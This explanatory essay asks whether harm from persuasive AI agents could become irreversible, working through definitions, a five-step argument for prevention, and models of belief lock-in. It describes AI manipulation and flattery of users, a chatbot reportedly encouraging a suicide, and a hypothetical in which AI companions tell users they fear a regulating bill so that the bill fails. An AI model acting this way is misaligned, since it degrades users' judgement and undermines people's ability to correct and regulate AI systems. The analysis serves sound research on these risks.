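# Why harm from persuasive AI might be hard to reverse

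## What separates an irreversible harm from a recoverable one

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that converses with people or acts over time and can change what they believe or choose, whether or not anyone built it to do so. Most run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) already found them in mental health and life-advice tools, general assistants and companion apps. Some of the harms they can do are older than computers, such as talking someone into a bad purchase or a false belief about a medicine. Someone usually notices such harm eventually and mostly corrects it.

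People notice and repair harm by using their own judgement and institutions such as courts, newspapers, universities and elections. If daily contact with persuasive agents wore these down, society would lose abilities it needs to notice the damage and recover from it. Some people conclude that preventing this kind of harm should take priority over preparing to recover from it. Whether they are right depends first on what "irreversible" means, which is less clear than it looks, and then on several facts about AI and people.

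### Three senses of "irreversible"

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A permanent loss can also be too minor to need a policy, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. Writers who warn of irreversible harm must therefore mean something narrower, but they often don't say what. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 scientific articles that substantively used one or both concepts, and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of them.

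A harm is recoverable if the people affected can return to a state about as good as before, soon enough to be useful and without too much expense or hardship. The standard is only "about as good" because repair rarely restores everything. United Nations guidelines on reparations, as summarized by the Forest Peoples Programme, distinguish restitution, which returns victims to their original situation (by giving back property, say, or freeing a prisoner), from compensation. Either can amount to recovery. But Sunstein argues that a species or a friendship is a different kind of good from money, so payment does not replace it. The ability to judge for oneself may well be a good of that kind, since a person whose assistant makes excellent decisions for her is arguably still worse off if she is unable to make them herself.

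A harm is irreversible when there is no way to return to the state before it, which can happen for different reasons. Sometimes nobody could undo the harm, however much money or time they had. Death and the extinction of a species are examples of this, which Buhr and colleagues call categorical irreversibility.

Much more often, somebody could undo the harm in principle, but too late to help or only with more money or effort than anyone will commit. This practical irreversibility comes in degrees. People can replant a lost forest, as Sunstein notes, so what matters is how expensive that is and how long it takes. Whether a harm counts as irreversible then depends heavily on the definition. Buhr and colleagues reprint two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery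 takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The sixth instead compares the recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. Suppose a false rumour spreads in a week and takes a year to die out. It is irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, the answer depends on who is asking, since a year is negligible to a historian but far too long for a candidate who faces an election next month.

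A change can be practically irreversible without being harmful. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "practically irreversible" for changes that make people dependent on a technology, and gives the example of electricity, which we could not try to eliminate now without very likely causing catastrophic loss of life. Few people would call electricity harmful for that reason. So even if someone showed that society could no longer do without its AI agents, they would still need separate evidence that this dependence was bad.

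The argument about persuasion depends mainly on a third possibility, that people could undo the harm given time and reasonable resources, but those who would have to act no longer can or no longer want to. Environmental writing touches on this kind of self-sealing harm but has little need for the idea. Buhr and colleagues cite the philosopher Holmes Rolston III's maxim that we should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that leaves us unable to restore it "if we later wish". The maxim takes the later wish for granted, which is reasonable because ruining a forest does not make people like ruined forests. But people whose judgement has been ruined might be content with their condition, or at least unable to tell what was missing.

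In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes an extreme case, an existential catastrophe in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* lays out his scheme for sorting such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them: nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. The entry borrows an example of an undesired dystopia from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the arrangement, but it is dangerous for anyone to stop first. These people want change but cannot bring it about, whereas most inhabitants of a desired dystopia do not want change. A profession or a religious community could become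 locked in the same way on a smaller scale.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. For persuasion, it seems more useful to sort irreversible harms by why repair fails, because each reason requires different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI might end or permanently cripple civilisation, sensibly argues that non-recovery by some arbitrary date does not establish permanence, and that a claim of irreversible loss must explain why realistic routes to restoration would remain closed. For self-sealing harm, this means explaining why the persuaded and their children do not give up the belief, and why foreigners who never shared it and the stubborn minority who never used the agents do not persuade them to.

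Repair is also hard to measure. Sunstein (2018) remarks in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders can perhaps never know whether an attempted repair was enough. When the harm is to people's judgement, they may not know either.

### The same error in two societies

Suppose a faulty AI assistant steers a company's customers towards expensive loans for three months. Customers compare the advice with their bank statements and complain, and a regulator orders the company to switch the service off and repay what they overpaid. Most of the damage is recoverable, though some may be permanent if a family lost its home and a marriage broke up over it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which ranks types of harm by how far people can reverse them, classes most financial harm as recoverable because compensation, jobs or aid can repair it.

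The same fault would be harder to reverse in a country whose people have stopped checking what their assistants tell them. Each person chose to stop, reasonably, because checking was tedious and the assistants were usually right. Journalists there research their stories with the same assistants, and the regulator's staff use them to sort complaints. When a customer asks about the interest on her loan, the assistant gives her a fluent explanation of why the rate is fair. Few complaints arrive, and those that do look like misunderstandings. The company could still switch the service off in an afternoon, as in the first country, but no one has a reason to ask for it, and no one could draw up a list of the victims.

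The two countries might lose the same amount of money, but in the second, the habits and institutions that would have found the error have decayed, and shutting down the AI would not immediately restore them. According to the same taxonomy, trust, culture and institutions may take decades to rebuild, which would make the harm practically irreversible even after people wanted to repair it again. The second country is hypothetical. Real populations include cranks, auditors, rival firms and foreign newspapers, and one competent sceptic with an audience might be enough to start the repair. How much of this variety would survive the wide use of AI agents is an empirical question.

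### Persuasion, independent judgement and epistemic capture

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Some authors use the word only for fair means. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses the broad definition and adds the condition that the target must be able, at least in principle, to resist, which excludes threats and force.

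Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by AI with three conditions: the output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it must do so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The opposite of manipulation is rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. People who change their minds for good reasons can usually say what those reasons were. Jones and Bergen use the word "played" for how people feel when they find out they were manipulated.

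In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. Selecting true facts to favor one side is also hard to classify. Intention adds a further difficulty, because many definitions of manipulation require it and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Defining manipulation by its effects avoids that dispute and also covers persuasion that no one planned. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him.

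Persuasion can cause irreversible harm without being manipulative. Rational persuasion can lead people astray when they lack a relevant fact. For example, good arguments might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing about the child's allergy. The assistants in the second country above could have been honest throughout, yet the population lost its independent judgement, which is the ability to form and check a belief without relying on the source that proposed it. Independent judgement doesn't require people to work everything out alone. A patient exercises it by taking a diagnosis to a second doctor, but not by asking the first doctor whether he is sure.

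When the loss extends to a group, the result may be epistemic capture, in which one or a few sources set the group's beliefs and its means of checking those beliefs depend on the same sources. A town with a single newspaper is not captured as long as readers can attend council meetings to check its reporting. Ten AI assistants would offer little protection if they all ran on the same underlying model. Jones and Bergen describe a path to capture in which people come to treat AI systems as colleagues or romantic partners, seek their advice and defer to them. They add that if advertising paid for these systems, as it has for web search, control over their biases could go to the highest bidder.

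Propaganda and advertising have always aimed at something like this, but El-Sayed and colleagues identify three things that conversation with an AI adds. The AI can adjust its approach to each reply. Over a long relationship, it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. And humans do not review the vast number of conversations. The last two make correction harder, because nobody sets out to reverse a change that neither the user nor anyone else has noticed.

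### The argument in five steps

Together, these ideas are an argument for prioritizing prevention. Here, a society's capacity to correct means the skills, independent sources, institutions and motives that let it find and fix its errors.

1. AI agents can change what many people believe.
2. The changes last, or the agents renew them as fast as they fade.
3. The changes weaken the capacity to correct.
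4. Past some point the situation maintains itself.
5. So effort before that point is worth more than effort after it.

Sceptics can object to step 1. Language models might add little to what advertisers and campaigners already achieve or, as Jones and Bergen also suggest, material for the two sides of a question might cancel out. When they wrote in 2024, it was unclear whether a model could out-argue a person, and later experiments address that directly. The point about cancelling is more interesting, but it applies only to the balance of opinion. Two opposed assistants may leave support for a tax unchanged, and both may still accustom their users to taking answers on trust.

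Recovery depends largely on whether the belief in step 2 persists by itself or only because the agent repeats it every morning. Switching the agent off does not remove a belief that persists by itself. A belief that depends on repetition should fade once the agent stops, so the harm is recoverable as long as someone is willing to stop the agent.

To support step 3, evidence has to show damage to the means of correcting false beliefs. For instance, people might lose the skill of checking a claim, or independent sources might close because nobody consults them. Evidence that many people hold a false belief is not enough. A million people can be wrong about the effects of a tariff while the statistical office still publishes its figures and the opposition still reads them, so the error can still be corrected.

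Step 4 describes lock-in, a state of beliefs, values or institutions that maintains itself and resists contrary evidence. Hysteresis is a milder condition in which a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause of the change is removed. If people cut their use of assistants back to last year's level and last year's habits of checking did not return, that would be hysteresis, though a larger effort might still bring the habits back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a society that hands its skills over to AI, in which the loss becomes abrupt beyond a threshold of AI capability. Recovery in the model is so slow that undoing a decade of delegation would take centuries of AI-free practice. This figure comes from the structure of the model. According to the paper, current evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but does not yet support the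 threshold.

Step 4 also involves a general dispute about whether the effects of most human actions fade over time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they may not, because values and institutions might become locked in this century. Even if that is right, persuasive agents might not be among the causes.

Step 5 is a conclusion about priorities, and it also depends on the assumption that early measures would work and would not cause comparable damage. A weaker version can hold even if step 4 is uncertain, because there is option value in keeping a choice open until more is known.

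Steps 1 and 2 can be true while steps 3 and 4 are false. Suppose that AI agents convince a third of a country that a vaccine is dangerous, and keep the belief alive for two years. People die who would otherwise have lived. But hospitals keep counting the deaths, foreign studies keep arriving, and some believers lose relatives and begin to ask questions. Eventually the belief collapses and parliament holds an inquiry. The deaths are categorically irreversible, but the society can correct its error because it still has the means to discover it. The number of deaths would make this a serious harm and justify a good deal of effort to prevent it, but money spent on faster detection and recovery might save as many lives as money spent on prevention.

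Step 3 might also hold without step 4. People's ability to check claims could decline for years, then improve again once schools taught it or a scandal made it seem worth having. The recovery would be slow and expensive, perhaps too slow for those who lived through the decline, but the case for prevention would still depend on ordinary comparisons of cost.

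## Arguments for and against a loss of the ability to correct

Much of the worry that AI could damage a society's judgement beyond repair comes from people who write about catastrophic risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagined software that produces the arguments most likely to convince any given audience of any given conclusion. He thought people could then hardly join a discussion without risking that somebody would hijack their values. His list of unusual ways for AI to end badly includes "memetic warfare" (a contest between self-spreading ideas) that leaves everyone effectively insane.

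### From persuasion tools to gradual disempowerment

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended a milder version in 2020. He used "persuasion tools" to mean anything from software that tests slogans on different audiences to chatbots and programs that coach a human persuader. Ideologies already compete for followers, and he expected their supporters to use such tools to win over outsiders and keep members from leaving. The balance between movements might not change if they all had equally good tools, but large movements have more money and data, so he expected fewer and stronger ideologies. He also expected fewer breakaway groups, because the centre of a movement would control its tools. The loss of breakaway groups probably matters most for correction, since dissenters inside a movement are often the first to notice its mistakes.

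Kokotajlo also argued that the important date in a catastrophe is the last day anybody can still prevent it, which may come long before the catastrophe. Worse public reasoning could bring that day forward by making a society slower to notice and solve all kinds of problems. He expected the decline in public reasoning to be gradual and fairly modest, partly because defences would improve too. He thought there was a 5% chance that this problem matters more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His evidence that the decline had already started was little more than an impression that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade.

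Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical about that decade. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) she suspects that most people who worried about epistemic decline were wrong, and that social media probably doesn't increase polarization. Her own argument starts from the fact that developers improve a model by scoring its output. They can score persuasion cheaply by paying people to chat with the model and then asking them what they believe. She calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. But developers need experts to check whether an explanation is correct, and in ethics or philosophy the experts don't agree on what a correct answer would look like. So a company that only wants satisfied customers may still end up with a system that tells people what they like to hear and confirms their misconceptions.

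Barnes then considers how ideologies pass from one generation to the next. Children now adopt only some of their parents' views, and ideas change as people pass them on. With better persuasion, children would adopt more of those views and the ideas would change less. This would favour the ideologies whose members work hardest to spread them, whether or not their claims are true. Parents who feared manipulation by a rival's AI would have another reason to shield their children from outside views. In the extreme case, she imagines isolated groups that cooperate badly, or stable authoritarian rule.

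She still judged the threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure, in which capable AI systems seek power for ends nobody gave them. She put 15% on "highly competent" persuasion becoming possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Persuasion counted as highly competent if a person who had been told the AI might lie would, about half the time, come away trusting it above other sources. She put 30% on an assistant that people consult more readily than their friends, and called all these numbers "very made-up".

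Kokotajlo and Barnes say more about how judgement might decline than about why it would stay low. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any mental work that people do, could remove the usual causes of a regime's end. An AI could outlast a human ruler because an operator can copy software exactly. It could also store the founder's aims in detail and go on applying them, avoiding the drift that comes with successors. AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, who might otherwise become disloyal.

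This argument concerns a regime with very capable and obedient AI, so it shows little about a society whose people merely rely on chatbots. Supporters of the idea have had doubts about it even for the far future. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this century may be decisive, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

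*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from mechanisms and historical analogy that humanity's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even if no ruler wanted it to. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have tended to fail when they neglected people's basic needs. Harmful beliefs have always needed living believers, and communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a ruinous belief might last much longer. People slowly became wary of spam and online radicalization, but they would have less time to become wary of new tricks.

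Some of the assistants in these scenarios now exist. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that millions of people use AI systems as companions and guides, and cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. They call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input and its actions change the information others encounter. They expect such agents to bring large benefits as well as risks. Between them, these authors suggest four ways correction could fail.

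### The people who must notice are the people affected

A woman might use an AI assistant for train times, recipes and tax forms, and find it right almost every time she can check. She begins to ask it about things she can't check, such as whether a new pension law is fair, and then lets it choose her morning news. Its summaries lean one way, perhaps because earlier users rated such summaries higher. When a friend sends her an article that criticises the assistant, she asks the assistant about it, gets a calm and well-sourced reply, and trusts her friend's judgment a little less.

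Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains why a person misled by an AI might never find out. People catch an unreliable human expert partly through contradictions, hesitation or breaches of professional standards. In his view, AI systems give no such clear signs, and people who rely on an AI to select their information may find it "nearly impossible" to recognise that the information is corrupt. This seems too strong for now, since Marchal and colleagues report that false statements remain a persistent problem, and each error that users catch warns them that the system is unreliable. The danger would be greater if developers fixed only the errors that users can see.

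A well-known objection to step 1, the claim that AI agents can change what many people believe, is that people are not so easily persuaded. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to weigh what others tell them. They compare it with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and tend to keep their old opinion when in doubt. Barnes makes a similar evolutionary argument. She adds that political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

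Mercier's argument is most convincing for short encounters with strangers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the AI would be unlike a salesman, because people will have good reason to trust what it tells them. The woman's assistant would probably satisfy the cautious listener Mercier describes, since it has been right for years and has no obvious motive to deceive her. Barnes also points out that human persuaders can spend only a little time on each person, and suggests that an AI without this limit might have about as much influence as "an opinionated and charismatic spouse".

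A reader of the salesman post commented that it describes a temptation to defer to a competent source, and that this is hardly persuasion. Such deference still counts under the broad definition of persuasion, but the distinction affects which remedies would work. A ban on flattery and emotional pressure would not help a woman who defers to her assistant because it is competent.

Too much vigilance could also do damage. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers AI that argues far better than any human but is not reliably truthful. Once its arguments are everywhere, finding an argument convincing is much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. It removes the reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false, as when someone learns that a thermometer they relied on is broken.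 People might sensibly respond by ignoring arguments altogether and judging speakers by whether they seem friendly or belong to the right group. That would make them harder to manipulate but also harder to correct. If the caution that counts against step 1 became general distrust, it could therefore support step 3, that the changes weaken the capacity to correct.

### Unused skills fade

Suppose a health ministry employs forty people to read clinical trials and decide which drugs to pay for. An AI system starts summarising the trials and is more accurate than the staff. When they overrule it, they are usually wrong, so they stop overruling it. Students hear that the work is disappearing and choose other subjects, and the university closes the course. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for this process, in which people stop building a skill because they expect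 AI to take it over. Fifteen years later, an update causes the system to rate one class of drugs too highly. The minister hears rumours of the problem and offers to pay for a review, but nobody is left with the skills to do it.

Every decision to defer in this story is reasonable. Lange sets out the argument for deferring, which philosophers first developed for human experts. According to this argument, if a source is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own opinion lowers your accuracy, so you should replace your reasons with the source's verdict.

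This leaves out how disagreements help people find the AI's errors. Suppose the ministry faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 20 wrong and a human reviewer gets 100 wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 116 questions, and the AI will be right about 98 of those, so the reviewer should defer. But the 116 disagreements include 18 of the AI's 20 errors, and a careful second look at them would find most of those errors. If the reviewer no longer forms her own opinion, the ministry can't use disagreements to choose which questions to recheck.

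Lange recommends treating the AI's verdict as one strong reason among others. Users would normally defer to it, but would reconsider if the question lay outside the area where the AI had proved reliable, if the AI showed bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagreed, or if they had evidence the AI had probably missed. This advice is sensible for the forty reviewers, but their successors, who never learned to read a trial, could apply very little of it.

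The same technology could strengthen people's judgement, which would count against step 3. Marchal and colleagues describe agents that find gaps in a user's knowledge, flag fallacies in political speeches, or help a patient question a doctor and spot conflicts of interest. An assistant could ask a student what she thinks of her essay's structure instead of offering to write the essay. Most of this is a proposal for how to build agents, and they acknowledge that users may find such help pedantic, so a company competing for satisfied customers has a reason to leave it out. Studies of AI users can show whether AI does more to strengthen or weaken judgement today.

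Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few engineers are worse off for having forgotten how to use a slide rule. But the ministry still needs to know how to read clinical trials so that it can check the system that now reads them.

### Sources that look independent share one origin

Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent writing a report on market sentiment. It finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other AI systems pick up the report and spread it. An investor who wants a second opinion might now find the claim in a newsletter, on a news site and in a rival assistant's answer, and she would reasonably trust it more because three sources repeat it. Agents with access to money could trade on the story, which would help make it look true. Marchal and colleagues fear a "verification crisis", in which nobody knows how to decide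 between competing claims.

Different models can also acquire the same quirk through their training data. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting are enough to bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but if a political slant spread in the same way, someone who compared answers from several companies' models would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

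Competition offers some protection, because a company gains by exposing its rivals' errors and a voter can ask one assistant to attack another's case. This answers step 1 only if the opposing sides are about equally persuasive, and Kokotajlo expected the best tools to be unevenly distributed. It answers step 3 only if the rivals make different mistakes and people listen to more than one of them, which the isolated groups that Barnes fears would not do. Marchal and colleagues suggest keeping some sources out of the loop in "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted and that libraries and universities would protect.

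True claims may also be easier to argue for than false ones, and experiments can test this. Kokotajlo thought it possible but improbable that truth would generally prevail. He was more hopeful about science, business and sports betting than about religion and politics, perhaps because bets are eventually settled. An advantage for truth would weaken step 1 wherever AI spreads falsehoods. It would do more to weaken step 4, the claim that the situation eventually maintains itself, because a small advantage could add up over years of argument. But it would be of little use to people who never hear the other side.

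### Users and owners defend the system

Suppose a legislature considers a bill to stop AI companions from pressing lonely users to stay online. Millions of people are fond of their companions, and many ask them about the bill. The companions reply that they are afraid of what the bill would do to them. Users write to their representatives, the company pays for advertisements, and the bill fails. The company earns more from the extra hours users spend online, so it has more to spend against the next bill.

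Correction can fail even when many people know about the harm, because others have the motive and the means to block it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines that AI entrepreneurs could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc with the employees, service firms and infrastructure providers whose incomes depend on AI. This bloc would defend the system and make further dependence seem normal.

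However, Jedlička mainly criticises the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people almost as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. People also often resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control, so Jedlička expects several paths, while the gradual scenarios tend to assume one.

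These objections challenge step 4. The point about resistance seems stronger when the harm is lost jobs than when it is lost judgement. A weaver knew that the loom was costing him wages, but the woman with the skewed morning news feels well informed. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. People who reject AI altogether are not necessarily better at finding its errors, and a movement against it could also spread false beliefs.

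Differences between countries are a better reason for hope. The ministry that lost its reviewers could hire some from a country that had kept them, and a foreign newspaper could print what the woman's assistant leaves out. This protection would weaken if a handful of companies supplied most of the world with the same few models.

One surviving check can sometimes restore the others, so step 4 probably requires several of these mechanisms to work at once. If the mechanisms were unrelated, that would be unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and the same may be true here. People who can no longer check claims rely more on a few shared sources, and the owners of those sources then have more money to defend them. It is partly a mathematical question how strong such links would have to be for the loss to sustain itself.

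## Mathematical models of beliefs that become locked in

Mathematical models of simplified societies can show how strong these links would have to be for beliefs to become locked in, and under what assumptions. Only evidence can show whether those assumptions hold for real people. In most of the recent models of people who learn from AI systems, the damage fades once its cause is gone. In a few, damage that passes a certain point lasts even after the cause is gone.

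### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a hundred people want to know how often a drug causes headaches. Each of them regularly makes an observation that is right on average but noisy. Anyone who simply averaged her own observations would get closer and closer to the truth. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, add an AI that learns from these people while they learn from it. In every round of their model:

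1. Each person makes a new observation and adds it to a private average.
2. The AI reads the beliefs that people stated in the previous round and combines them into one estimate.
3. Each person combines her private average with the AI's previous estimate, and states the result as her belief.

In the third step, each person mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence. The estimate is partly based on her own earlier opinion, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Qiu and colleagues think developers make a similar mistake when they train models on people's preferences as if earlier models had not influenced those preferences.

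Confidence has an exact meaning here. It is the precision of a belief (one divided by its variance), which we can think of as the number of observations the belief is worth. Trust is the factor by which someone multiplies another's claimed confidence. With trust of 0.1, a person counts an estimate supposedly worth 50 observations as if it were worth 5. Whether the group reaches the truth depends on which side of this threshold it is:

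(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

N is the number of agents including the AI, so N − 1 is the number of people. λ1 is the AI's trust in each person, and λ2 is each person's trust in the AI. The product (N − 1)λ1λ2 is how much of one unit of the AI's confidence returns to it after a round trip. Each of the N − 1 people accepts a share λ2 of that unit, and the AI then accepts a share λ1 of what each person reports back. If more than one unit returns, the loop amplifies itself.

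With a hundred people and one AI, N is 101. If trust is 0.09 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each echo is weaker than the last, fresh observations outweigh it, and beliefs reach the truth. If trust is 0.11, the product is 1.21. An echo now grows by 21% on each round trip and is almost 14,000 times its original size after fifty, while new observations keep arriving at the same steady rate. The early observations swamp the later ones, and the group becomes ever more certain of whatever value they happened to suggest. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching exactly the true value is then zero. (Their theorem prints the symbol for the private average, which would still reach the truth. The proof concerns the combined belief.)

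"False" therefore means only "not exactly true", and the error may be tiny. In the example with trust of 0.11, roughly the first twenty rounds dominate the final belief, and the independent errors of a hundred people mostly cancel. Working through the update rule gives a typical final error of about 3% of the typical error in a single observation, which is too small to matter to most people. The loop would do real damage if the early observations shared a bias, perhaps because everyone had read the same mistaken news story. Without the AI, better observations would eventually correct the bias, but above the threshold they come too late to change the belief much.

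The trust needed to meet the condition falls as the number of users rises. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a conversation with 5 friends. If the AI divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the loop would amplify beliefs only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

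Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model played an authority that read the group's opinions and advised each person. On all four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average had started close to 0.5.

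The prompts may explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert and required it to choose among the group's existing opinions, and they required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. Repeated copying from a limited stock of opinions tends to reduce variety even without an AI. Nobody in the simulation made fresh observations, so the group had no new evidence that could correct its beliefs. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, and the same authors' analysis of real ChatGPT conversations gave more mixed results.

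### Whether the truth returns when trust falls

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but their main theorem assumes that trust never changes. Suppose the hundred people complete fifty round trips with trust of 0.11, and then a scandal reduces it to 0.09 in both directions. Each round trip now multiplies the inflated confidence by 0.81, so it returns to its original size after about 45 more. Meanwhile, everyone's private average has been getting more accurate. As the inflated confidence shrinks, these averages outweigh it, and the group reaches the truth.

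A second theorem, in the paper's appendix, allows trust to change, but only slowly, and assumes that the loop always stays above the threshold. It shows that lock-in can survive fluctuations in trust. It does not rule out this recovery, because it does not cover a fall below the threshold. In terms of step 2 of the argument for prevention, the false belief lasts because the AI keeps renewing it.

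The speed of recovery depends on how far trust falls. If trust dropped only to 0.099, the product would be 0.98 and the same recovery would take about 470 round trips. If people stopped trusting the AI altogether, they would return to their private averages in the next round.

Such a sudden recovery seems implausible. It happens because people in the model never stop observing and keep a perfect record of their own observations, separate from what the AI told them. Real people often forget where they learned something. If people merged the two records and became as confident as someone who had made 14,000 observations, they would need about 14,000 new ones to match the weight of the old belief. The harm could then be practically irreversible even after the AI was gone.

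An AI that updates more slowly might do less damage in the first place. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a related model of an AI that combines people's beliefs. They find that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of environments. They also find that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

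### Edited posts and out-of-date assistants

An AI can also change beliefs by editing what people say to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, and models from different companies often shifted them the same way, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

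The researchers then modelled what such small shifts could do in a social network. Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1, and repeatedly updates their current opinion to a weighted average of their innate opinion and the opinions in other people's posts. The weight on the innate opinion is the person's stubbornness. Suppose stubbornness is 0.2, the average innate opinion is 0.40, friends influence each other equally, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.70. One round of edits shifts the average post by 0.03. Readers absorb the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again, until the average opinion settles at about 0.49, a shift nearly three times the size of the first. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let an AI edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a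 single round of edits.

Removing the AI would undo this. In the worked example, the gap would shrink by a fifth at each step, so only about a tenth would remain after ten steps. Opinions return because the model assumes that innate opinions never change. That assumption might be reasonable for adults during an election campaign, but it is less reasonable for children who form their first opinions by reading edited posts.

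Platforms can also influence the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to a user's post, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers removed X's guidelines for Grok one by one and traced the imbalance to a single guideline, which was to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample was small, and another language model judged which side each statement supported. Still, this looks like an easy harm to reverse, since X could delete the guideline in minutes. The researchers could find the cause because X had published its guidelines.

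Personal assistants could also hold people back by keeping their values as they were. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a model in which each user has an assistant that estimates her values. Experience pulls her towards the values that would serve her best in present conditions. The assistant's estimate lags behind her actual values, so its influence pulls her back towards the values she used to hold.

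People in this model keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, whether or not either of them is right. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". An assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape, because she underestimates how outdated its picture of her has become.

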